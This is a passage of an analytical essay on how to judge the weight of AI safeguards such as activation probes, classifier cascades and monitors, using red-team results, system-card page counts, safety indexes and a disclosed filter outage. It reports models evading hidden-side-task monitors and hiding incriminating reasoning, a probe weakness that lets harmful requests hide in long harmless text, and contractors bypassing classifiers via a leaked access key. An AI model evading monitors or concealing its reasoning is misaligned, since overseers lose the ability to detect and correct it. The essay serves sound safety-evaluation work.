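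Later models did about as well. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs completed one task on Opus 5 in roughly 100 hours, and that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan completed none in 150 attempts per task. Trajectory Labs also sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over 74 hours and never got a working exploit from the model alone. Four sessions did produce a working exploit, but Anthropic says a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps each time. A probe on Fable 5.1 can't detect steps supplied by another model. Gray Swan's attacker also tried 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions on Fable 5.1, and got useful information on two of the borderline ones.

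UK AISI had more success against GPT-5.6. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects to find similar ones. Four private testing organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it addressed everything they found.

These results don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are better than OpenAI's. OpenAI let UK AISI read the safety reasoner's thinking, the policy's exact wording and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which a real attacker would have. UK AISI's test of Fable 5 was short and required new methods, and the institute warned against using its timing to compare safeguards. A developer that gives testers more access will tend to publish worse results, so ranking companies by jailbreaks found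 would favor those that give testers less access.

All of these tests attacked complete systems, so they don't show which layer stopped a failed attack. The developers can see which component flagged each conversation. Anthropic could publish how many of the 100,000 public attempts in the bug bounty the model refused by itself, how many the probe escalated and how many the classifier model then cleared. These counts would give more information about the probe than the success rate does, without revealing any attack methods.

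### A few subjects against every answer

The best reason to think that probes matter less than their coverage suggests is that they are built to detect very few things, whereas preference training affects every answer. Fable 5's cyber probe runs on every conversation, but nearly all of them contain nothing it is meant to detect. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers are not meant to catch fraud, scams without malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) names three areas with special safeguards on that model: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model itself.

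For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages on Mythos 5 without its live safeguards and on Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on. The two share the same underlying model, so the difference should show what the classifiers add. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of the requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%. The error margins are about 0.2 points, so the classifiers made no measurable difference.

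This is close to an experiment that removes the whole screen, including the probe, and by that measure the screen's weight is about zero. The requests were plain, though, and the model's training had already handled about 97% of them. In the red-team sample from *Constitutional Classifiers*, people had written the prompts to get past refusals, and the classifiers provided most of the protection.

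The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, did make a difference. With Anthropic's Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5's rate of harmless responses rose to 98.51%, removing about half of the failures. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt raised the share of appropriate responses from 58% to 96%. For Fable 5.1, which Anthropic tested without its real-time probes, the system prompt cut failures on single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. A page of instructions uses little compute and might get a sentence in a system card, so compute share and page share would understate its importance as easily as they understate the probe's.

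OpenAI's figures also give a rough idea of how much harm falls outside the subjects its probes cover. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI had it answer real conversations from the previous model's traffic. OpenAI estimated that, per million turns, about 700 would contain disallowed sexual content, 200 a disallowed response about mental health, and 86 harassment. The activation classifiers in the card cover only biology, chemistry and cyber misuse, so preventing these cases depends on training and other filters.

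Counting cases, however, gives a crude joke the same weight as a pathogen recipe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those 986 cases does one unit of harm and that a successful biological attack would do ten million. A probe that lowered the chance of such an attack by one in ten thousand over the same million turns would prevent 1,000 units of harm, slightly more than eliminating all the other cases. Developers chose biology and cyber because they think the worst outcomes there are that much worse. Anyone who thinks they exaggerate those risks should give probes a much lower weight, and testing a classifier can't settle that disagreement.

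Probes are also narrow partly by choice. The LASR Labs probe looked for any high-stakes conversation, and adding another probe takes almost no compute, but false alarms add up. If a developer ran twenty screens on different subjects, each wrongly flagging a different 0.05% of traffic, about 1% of exchanges would get a false flag. Every new subject also needs its own rules, labelled examples and threshold.

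Safeguards that cover only a few subjects can still be noticeable to users, as with Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. (The Sonnet 4.5 system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one session can contain many exchanges.) By November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If those two subjects account for all the blocks, cyber must have made up about three-quarters of them on Fable 5.1 to produce a 55% drop overall.

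Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks had added no protection against jailbreaks. The number of blocks is therefore another poor measure of a safeguard's importance, since it favors overcautious filters.

### Watching the model instead of the user

Safety training is meant to prevent misalignment as well as misuse. Misalignment here means a model doing something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting data or getting around a restriction to finish a task. OpenAI's method for detecting this in GPT-6 Astra is almost the opposite of a probe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". The system parallels one that OpenAI uses internally, which monitors whole sequences of actions along with the model's written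 reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose this over a method that uses less compute. One likely reason is that the same action, such as deleting a folder, can be harmless or a serious violation depending on what the user authorised. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, probes and fast classifiers did not take written rules into account. If that holds more generally, a monitor for unauthorised actions has to reason about the text it reads, which takes compute.

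Anthropic also uses a large model as its main offline monitor, and recently switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. In one test of whether a model can carry out a hidden side task, Mythos 5.1 still got past the Opus 4.8 monitor in 13.9% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 22% when it didn't. Help Net Security reports that for Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run.

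Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss what the model doesn't write down, a weakness that probes might avoid. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond the written reasoning. Reading activations is an obvious candidate, although OpenAI doesn't name it. However, a probe for misalignment would need examples of a model misbehaving, which are harder to collect than examples of people asking for exploits.

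Compute share would rank OpenAI's monitor far above both other safeguards. Suppose the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the model it checks. A probe with the 0.001% overhead from the Gemma example would then use a ten-thousandth as much as the monitor on the same text. With enough traffic, the monitor would also use more compute than preference training. But OpenAI ranks alignment above monitoring, calling model alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

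A company has every commercial reason to avoid a large running cost, so if it accepts one for a safeguard, it must think the safeguard is useful. A high compute share is therefore some evidence of importance. But a developer would run a probe at 0.001% of its compute whether it stopped two attacks or a thousand, so a low share is not evidence that a safeguard is unimportant.

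## What system cards and transparency indexes count

Developers keep most compute figures for their safeguards private, so outsiders often judge a company's priorities from what it publishes. System cards are free and come out with every major release, and anyone can count their pages or list the techniques in them. The card for Claude Fable 5 is a useful first test because it covers both a live probe and many studies of the model's internals.

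Anthropic describes how the live cyber probe works in about half a page of a 319-page document, or roughly 0.16%. The pre-release analysis of the model's internals takes up about 20 pages, or 6.3%. Another five pages cover experiments that suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, and three more cover emotion probes that researchers applied to the model during interviews about its own circumstances. Together, these studies fill about 28 pages, 56 times the space given to the live probe.

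A forecaster who counted all of this as "internals-based methods" would report that they take up about 9% of the pages, but almost all of those pages cover work that never blocks a user's message. Page share can therefore overstate the importance of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) while understating the importance of the probe.

The headings make it easy to mistake pre-release tests for the live safeguard. The nine-page section "Automated monitoring of internal activations", which starts on page 161, covers pre-release tests for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. The live probe is under "Mitigations and deployment", a heading that mentions neither probes nor activations. A search for the word "probe" wouldn't isolate it, because it would also find the emotion probes.

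### A counting rule for three cards

A count needs a fixed rule so that other people can repeat it. For the table, a section's length is the page where the next section in the contents list starts minus the page where it starts. The table covers the Fable 5 card, the Anthropic card for Fable 5.1 and the OpenAI card for GPT-5.6. For the last two, the total is the page where the final listed section starts, so the percentages are slightly too high.

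| Subject of the section | Fable 5 (319 pages) | Fable 5.1 (about 210 pages) | GPT-5.6 (about 80 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the live screen works | 1 page (0.3%) | 1 page (0.5%) | 2 pages (2.5%) |
| Tests of the live screen | 4 pages (1.3%) | 7 pages (3.3%) | 2 pages (2.5%) |
| Analysis of the model's internals | 20 pages (6.3%) | 4 pages (1.9%) | no section |
| Tests of the model's written reasoning | 7 pages (2.2%) | 3 pages (1.4%) | 7 pages (9%) |

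Sections start partway down a page, so each count can be off by almost a page. That error is small for a 20-page section but can double or halve the count for a one-page section. The Fable 5 probe counts as a full page under this rule instead of half a page because its section also explains the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Between June and September, the share for model internals fell from 6.3% to 1.9%. Both models had a live cyber probe, and there is no sign that Anthropic cut its research on internals by two-thirds in three months. The September card was about 110 pages shorter and had a much shorter section on internals. OpenAI's card has no such section, so OpenAI would score zero on this row, although two of its three GPT-5.6 models run activation classifiers.

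Comparisons between companies are even more misleading. OpenAI appears to give live screening eight times the share of its pages that Anthropic does in the Fable 5 card. But OpenAI wrote only twice as much about it, two pages instead of one, and the rest of the difference comes from publishing a document a quarter as long. OpenAI's two pages also cover all its real-time safeguards, including those that don't read activations.

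The share of a system card that is about a technique depends heavily on what one counts, and a forecaster could defend either of two counts for preference training in the Fable 5 card. The first includes only descriptions of the training. Anthropic describes everything it did to the model after pretraining in one sentence and also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", so preference training gets less space than the probe. The second count includes the sections on harmlessness and alignment, which mostly test the behaviour that preference training produced and run to 137 pages, or 43% of the card.

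Page counts also don't reflect where something appears. OpenAI introduces activation classifiers on the first page of the GPT-5.6 card, in a list of the six most important things to know. Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5 mentions "cybersecurity classifiers" but not the probe. Most people who open a long document read the summary and little else, so more of them probably see one clause on page 1 than half a page on page 57.

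### How many techniques is one cascade?

Technique counts depend on how finely someone divides the system, though padding a description doesn't change them. Fable 5's cyber screen can count as one technique (a classifier system), two (a probe and a classifier model), or four (those two, the rule that combines their results, and the fallback to a weaker model).

Suppose a developer has three other techniques: trained refusals, offline monitoring and account bans. If the cascade has $k$ listed parts, and $j$ of them use activations, the share of internals-based techniques is

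$$\frac{j}{3 + k}$$

The share of techniques counted as internals-based changes with how the cascade is listed, even though the running system stays the same. If the cascade is listed as one technique, the share is 0% or 25%, depending on whether the counter treats the whole cascade as internals-based. If it is listed as two parts, the share is 20%. If it is listed as four, the share is 29%, because both the probe and the combining rule use activations.

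Counting safeguards by subject gives different numbers again. Anthropic says the new safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and frontier AI development. These add to the older biological and chemical classifiers it runs on all recent frontier models. A reader could therefore count one, four or five safeguards from the same paragraph.

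OpenAI's card contains two incompatible lists of safeguards. The summary on page 1 lists four parts of the safety stack: safety training, activation classifiers, real-time scanning of conversations, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. The later chapter on safeguards has nine headings, including threat modelling, red-teaming by outsiders and security controls, but none of them mentions activation classifiers. Activation classifiers would therefore make up 25% of a count based on the summary and none of a count based on the headings.

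Public summaries can leave out the probe altogether. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a site with short accounts of each model, mentions "automated filters" for chemical and biological weapons in its description of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such a filter might use a probe, a classifier model or both. The description of Opus 5.5 mentions only "ASL-3 protections" in the same place. Someone counting safeguards from these pages would learn that live screening exists, but not which technique it uses.

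### Why developers write so little about working safeguards

Attackers can read system cards too, which gives developers a reason to leave some details out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says it removed proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Anthropic gave similar reasons for redacting its February 2026 report on sabotage risks, but it showed the removed text to an internal team that stress-tests such reports and planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

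The strength of the security argument for withholding details depends on the detail. Disclosing that a probe exists reveals little that an attacker can use, because an attacker using a hosted model can't see its activations. But disclosing that the probe averages its scores over the whole prompt would be a serious mistake. An attacker could then hide a harmful request in harmless text, which got past the mean probe in about 99% of the long attacks Kramár and colleagues tried. Layer choices, thresholds and window lengths probably fall between these two cases.

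Commercial secrecy is harder to assess because outsiders can't tell whether a company calls details "proprietary" to protect a valuable design or just to avoid embarrassment. A probe that saves several percent of serving compute is worth money, and a competitor could quickly copy a good design.

A more innocent explanation for the half page in the Fable 5 card is that earlier work already covers much of the approach. Anthropic notes that it follows the company's work on constitutional classifiers, which the card links to. A safeguard that has changed little since the last paper needs only a short description, whereas studies of a model's internals produce new results for each model. If so, page share measures novelty more than importance, and a safeguard would lose pages as it became routine, even though the developer would be relying on it most by then.

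Companies also have reasons to publish research on model internals at length that are unrelated to how much it protects users, though this doesn't make the research unimportant. A finding that a model internally represents its own actions as misbehaviour, without saying so in its output, attracts more readers than a false-positive rate and helps a company recruit researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that some outside reviewers question safety work such as interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That criticism applies to a pre-release study that finds a problem without fixing it, but not to a live probe that can trigger a block.

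### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing. The best-known attempt to measure it is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was.

Their method had three steps. They collected the scores of many language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then reduced those scores to one capability score $c$ per model, using the weighted mix that best captured the differences among models (the first principal component). Finally, they ranked the models by $c$ and by their score $s$ on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

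$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(c), \operatorname{rank}(s)\big)$$

A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always score as safer. The researchers found correlations of about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report "safety progress" on either test by releasing a more capable model. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models also know more dangerous information.

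These results come from models several generations old, and the exact correlations have probably changed. The method is still useful because it separates what a safety technique adds from what capability would have provided anyway. A high correlation does not prove that a technique is useless. If probes work better on the activations of larger models, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suspect, users will be safer even though the improvement came from scale.

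Safety-washing can also occur outside benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment finds that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This finding is a judgement by reviewers and much less precise than a correlation, but it covers behaviour that no benchmark measures.

Readers can't identify safety-washing in either sense from a page count. Whether Anthropic's 20 pages on internals are safety-washing or legitimate safety work depends on whether they affected training or release decisions. The half page on the probe would be safety-washing if the probe never ran. To find out, someone has to check what happened after the company wrote those pages.

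### What the two main indexes reward

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses published material to rate 13 companies on 100 indicators. The accompanying paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is about how open the companies are, not how safe their models are.

Under one indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a developer discloses which of seven methods it uses to acquire data, such as crawling the web or paying people to write examples. The explanatory note uses RLHF as an example. This part of the index therefore treats preference training as a source of data, and readers can't learn from even a complete answer how often the trained model refuses a harmful request.

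The Transparency Index is intended to score how much companies disclose rather than how well their safeguards work, so it would be a mistake to use it as a safety ranking. Scores from different years also need careful comparison. Stanford CRFM added indicators in 2025 and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company could publish as much as before and still score lower. The 2025 edition came out before OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, so it can't show how disclosing them would affect a score.

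The second index tries to measure safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Information sharing has the most indicators, with ten, followed by current harms with nine and risk assessment with six. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance have four each. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, relying largely on public policies, research, reporting, and company disclosures. The institute also surveyed the companies, but four of the nine did not answer.

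Openness helps a company's grade, but it doesn't seem to decide the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for information sharing (B+, B- and B-) and their worst for existential safety (D+, D+ and D). In a rough check that converts the letter grades to numbers and weights the six areas equally, Anthropic comes first with 2.55 and OpenAI second with 2.10. Leaving out information sharing lowers their scores to 2.40 and 1.98 but doesn't change the order of the nine companies.

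This check removes only the direct reward for disclosure. The other five areas also depend heavily on public documents, so a company with a good but undisclosed safeguard could still do badly in them. The current-harms indicators come closest to measuring effects, but they assess a company's whole record, so it is hard to trace any part of a grade to one probe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

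Timing is another problem. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades in the July index could not reflect Anthropic's Fable 5 card, published on June 9, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, published on July 9. When safeguards change several times a year, an annual or half-yearly index will often describe a system that the developer has already replaced.

### Eleven months without the filter

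All these measures rely on the assumption that documented safeguards are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, until April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The company had first deployed models with those classifiers in May 2025, the same month as its ASL-3 safeguards report.

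The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with a basic technical background who might want help making a known weapon.

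The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The gap could last so long because a team that tracks how many conversations a classifier flags won't notice traffic that never reaches the review system. To find such a gap, the team would have to send known harmful test prompts through every route into the model and check that each one triggered a block.

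Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 more came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

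Anthropic removed the safeguard for eleven months and nothing bad seems to have happened, but this is weak evidence about how much the classifiers matter. If none of 50,000 people attempted misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000 (the usual 95% limit), or 6,000 people on a service with 100 million users. This calculation assumes that contractors behave like the public and that the search missed nothing. Contractors are probably a much safer group, because they were working for pay, mostly in short conversations.

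A technique count taken during the gap would have correctly included the biological classifiers, because they were running on public traffic. Neither that count nor the page share would have changed when Anthropic fixed the problem. Coverage would have changed, but Anthropic itself had the wrong figure for it. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of that period from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

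The same platforms had a second failure alongside this gap. A few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. For about two weeks, they could use it without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem. Together, the two incidents suggest that people may find it easier to use a route without a safeguard than to evade detection by one, and red-teaming a probe or a classifier model won't reveal such a route.

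Even a safeguard that works as described can cover far less than its name suggests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it monitors its staff's use of Claude. One monitor reads all output that includes written reasoning from the most common coding-agent setups, but only 5% of similar output from other tool use. A second samples 25% of the prompts and outputs where an agent might take a consequential action. For some other traffic, the rate is 0.2% or 0.02%. A count of techniques would list all of this as "offline monitoring".

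According to the same account, Anthropic disclosed the 133 million exchanges in section 4.5.8.2.2 of a 186-page document. One of the most important facts about its biological safeguards took up an almost negligible share of the pages.

### The case for counting disclosures anyway

Disclosure counts have a large advantage over compute share because anyone can check them. Two people who apply the same counting rule to the same system card should get page counts within one page of each other. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much compute its probe uses, so a page count is better for settling a bet.

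Yes-or-no questions make better use of this advantage than totals do. The cards for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 each confirm a live probe in about a sentence, and adding 50 pages to either card wouldn't change that. The number of leading developers that say they run a live probe is a sound basis for forecasting adoption, but it doesn't measure the safeguard's weight.

The law also makes some disclosures more dependable than voluntary ones. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic says it wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the rules seem to make companies write more. The institute also judged that the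 frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

Publication can also change what a company does. The first Fable 5 card included a plan to weaken some answers without telling users. Many users objected, and Anthropic dropped the plan within two days. The passage was a tiny part of the card, but it probably had more effect on how Fable 5 treats its users than any of the long chapters.

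Outside reviewers can test a company's claims as well as count its disclosures if the company gives them access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with changes the updated review had anticipated. The published text made specific claims, and the private material let the reviewers test them properly.

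The August Risk Report includes a review by an instance of Mythos 5, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the reviewer objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Readers still don't know what happened in that incident, and they couldn't have learned from a count of published pages that it was missing.

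Counting admitted failures would be even more misleading than counting techniques. Anthropic says it published the contractor gap partly so that other developers would check for the same problem, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a rival. Scoring companies by the failures they report would put Anthropic near the bottom and reward any company that had never checked for failures.

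## How easily each measure could be gamed

Any measure can become unreliable once money or reputation depends on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

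No regulator or customer is known to reward developers for the compute share or page share of their probes, so developers have little reason to manipulate either number today. That would change if a safety index or a government buyer adopted one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the damage depends on how much effort goes into optimising the measure. Using a measure to settle a private bet between two forecasters prompts almost no such effort, but making it a condition of a large contract could prompt a lot.

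### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it represents. All four can affect measures of a probe's importance, and two can occur without dishonesty.

Regressional failure happens because a measure contains noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. If the measure is $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, the best estimate of the goal is

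$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} \, M$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the goal and the noise. Technique count fits this model fairly well. The number of techniques on a developer's list depends partly on how many safeguards it has and partly on how finely the person writing the list divides them. If both vary equally across developers, a developer with ten more techniques than average probably has about five more safeguards. The other five come from the way the list is written.

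Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among the separate classifiers that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, compute was a reasonable guide to accuracy. A probe uses far less compute than any of them, yet the better probes were more accurate than the second-smallest classifier. Someone who extended the trend down to a probe's compute would expect the probe to catch almost nothing.

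In causal failure, someone changes the measure directly without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters test scores, which teaches the students nothing. Page share is open to this because length and quality can have a common cause. A developer that has tested a safeguard thoroughly will have more to write about it, but a developer can also add pages without doing more tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in preference training. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

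Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant use the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. If a government rewarded developers for GPU-hours spent on safety, developers could run up GPU-hours just to collect the reward. Padding a system card to score better on an index is also adversarial, because the developer does the padding and the people who compile the index do the measuring, although the mechanism is the same as in the teacher example.

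Gaming a measure can waste effort or make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is extremely large. Padding is the weak form because it doesn't change how safe users are. A target for compute share could produce the strong form. Anthropic's cascade with a probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, so a developer trying to report a high share of compute spent on safety would have a reason to reject the probe and accept a worse system.

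### Compute share, technique count and page share

Only the developer has the data needed to calculate compute share. A cloud provider may know how many chips a customer rents, but not which calculations were for safety. The easiest way to raise a probe's share is to count the guarded model's forward pass as part of the probe's compute. In the hypothetical year of service worked out earlier, this raises the probe from 0.1% of safety compute to 98.8% without changing how the system runs. A developer can also raise the share by redefining the total, for instance by moving jailbreak searches from "safety" to "testing".

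Adding a redundant monitor is a far more expensive way to raise compute share than changing the accounting in a spreadsheet. Suppose a developer with the Gemma cascade also runs a 4B classifier on every token and ignores its verdicts. Its screening compute rises from 0.74% of serving compute to about 15.6%. If serving the model costs a billion dollars a year, the useless classifier accounts for about $150 million. No company would spend that much while it could get a similar effect from a spreadsheet. However, the redundant monitor would survive an audit of the arithmetic, so an auditor would have to ask whether anyone acts on its output.

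A technique count relies on a public list, but the design behind that list is private. A developer can split one cascade into four entries by editing a sentence. It can also lengthen the list truthfully by running redundant probes. Kramár and colleagues kept only the best of a hundred versions of each probe, but a developer could keep ten and run them all. If the list also had three other techniques and one classifier model, running ten probes instead of one would raise its internals-based share from one in five to ten in fourteen, or 71%. The ten probes would agree on nearly everything and add about 0.01% to serving compute. A careful reader might suspect duplication but couldn't confirm it without the probes' scores.

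Page share is the easiest of the three measures to check because everyone has the data, but it is also easy to game. To raise the live probe's share of the Fable 5 card to 5%, Anthropic would have to add about 16 pages on the probe, which it could fill with score charts for different languages and subjects. A language model could draft the text in minutes. Anthropic could also raise the share by moving other chapters into separate documents. Any reader could see either change, but readers might disagree about whether the added charts are padding or welcome detail.

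### Coverage, decision share and replacement cost

The alternatives track a safeguard's work more closely, but a developer can manipulate them too.

A probe whose threshold is too high for any score to reach protects nobody, but its coverage is still 100% because it examines every exchange. Red-teamers would probably notice within hours, because attacks that the classifier model used to stop would start to succeed. It is harder to notice when a developer leaves a route out of the total, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms for eleven months, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone.

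Decision share is the fraction of exchanges that a safeguard settles by itself. In the shadow test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe settled 94.5% and escalated the rest. Raising the threshold until it escalated only 1% would increase its decision share to 99%, but more attacks would get past it. This is the most worrying case of the six because the developer would save money. The classifier model would process fewer exchanges, cutting serving compute by about 0.7%, or roughly $7 million a year on a billion-dollar bill. The change might go unnoticed for a long time, since successful attacks on these systems are so rare that even a large red-teaming campaign can miss a moderate rise. Publishing the probe's miss rate on a fixed set of attacks beside its decision share would show whether it was missing more attacks as its decision share rose.

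A developer can inflate replacement cost by choosing a flattering baseline. Anthropic's system with a probe saves six times as much compute against the exchange classifier as against the cascade that came before it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the compute for all the systems, so readers can choose their own baseline, but a less open developer could publish only the larger saving. It could also invent a wasteful alternative that it never meant to build. Nobody could use logs to refute a claim about a system that never ran, but engineers at other companies could refute it if the developer had to describe the baseline.

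| Measure | Who holds the data | Cheapest way to move it | Cost | Who could notice | How easy to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | The developer | Charge the forward pass to the probe | None | Staff, or an auditor with the accounts | Very easy, because outsiders can't see the accounts |
| Technique count | The public has the list, the developer the design | Split or rename entries | A few words | Readers who compare lists | Easy, because every entry can be true |
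| Page share | Everyone | Pad the section or shorten the rest | A few hours of writing | Any reader | Easy, but in plain view |
| Coverage | The developer | Run a probe that never escalates, or leave out a route | Almost none | Red-teamers for the probe, perhaps nobody for the route | Easy to inflate, but attack tests expose an idle probe |
| Decision share | The developer | Raise the threshold | Negative, since it saves compute | Staff at once, red-teamers slowly | Very easy, and harmful because it lets attacks through |
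| Replacement cost | The developer | Choose a wasteful baseline | None | Engineers elsewhere, if they can see the baseline | Fairly easy, but harder with a published baseline |

None of the six measures is hard to game. They differ more in who would find out, and by that standard page share is the best of them and compute share is poor.

### Is spending more honest than words?

There is still a serious argument for using compute share. Anyone can write a paragraph about safety, but GPU-hours cost money, and a company could have used them to train or sell a product. Economists call this a costly signal, and Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave the standard account. In his example, employers can learn something about a worker from a degree even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get.

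Compute doesn't quite meet Spence's condition, because a GPU-hour costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. The difference has to come from what each thinks the safety work is worth. Let $C$ be the cost of the compute, $B$ the benefit to the company's reputation or sales, and $v$ the value that the company places on the safety work itself. The company will spend if

$$B + v > C$$

A company that places no value on safety has $v = 0$ and spends only when $B > C$. Spending therefore shows concern for safety only when the outside reward is smaller than the cost. If a $200 million contract required heavy spending on monitors, such a company would run the $150 million classifier from the earlier example and ignore its output.

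Even in the favourable case, the signal reveals only $v$, what the company believes the work is worth, and the company may be wrong. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so a developer that chose Flash Lite would have sent a stronger signal but ended up with a worse detector. And when protection is as cheap as a probe, even a company that values it enormously would spend almost nothing on it.

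### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known attempt to signal with compute share came in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, described the number in terms close to the costly-signal argument, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

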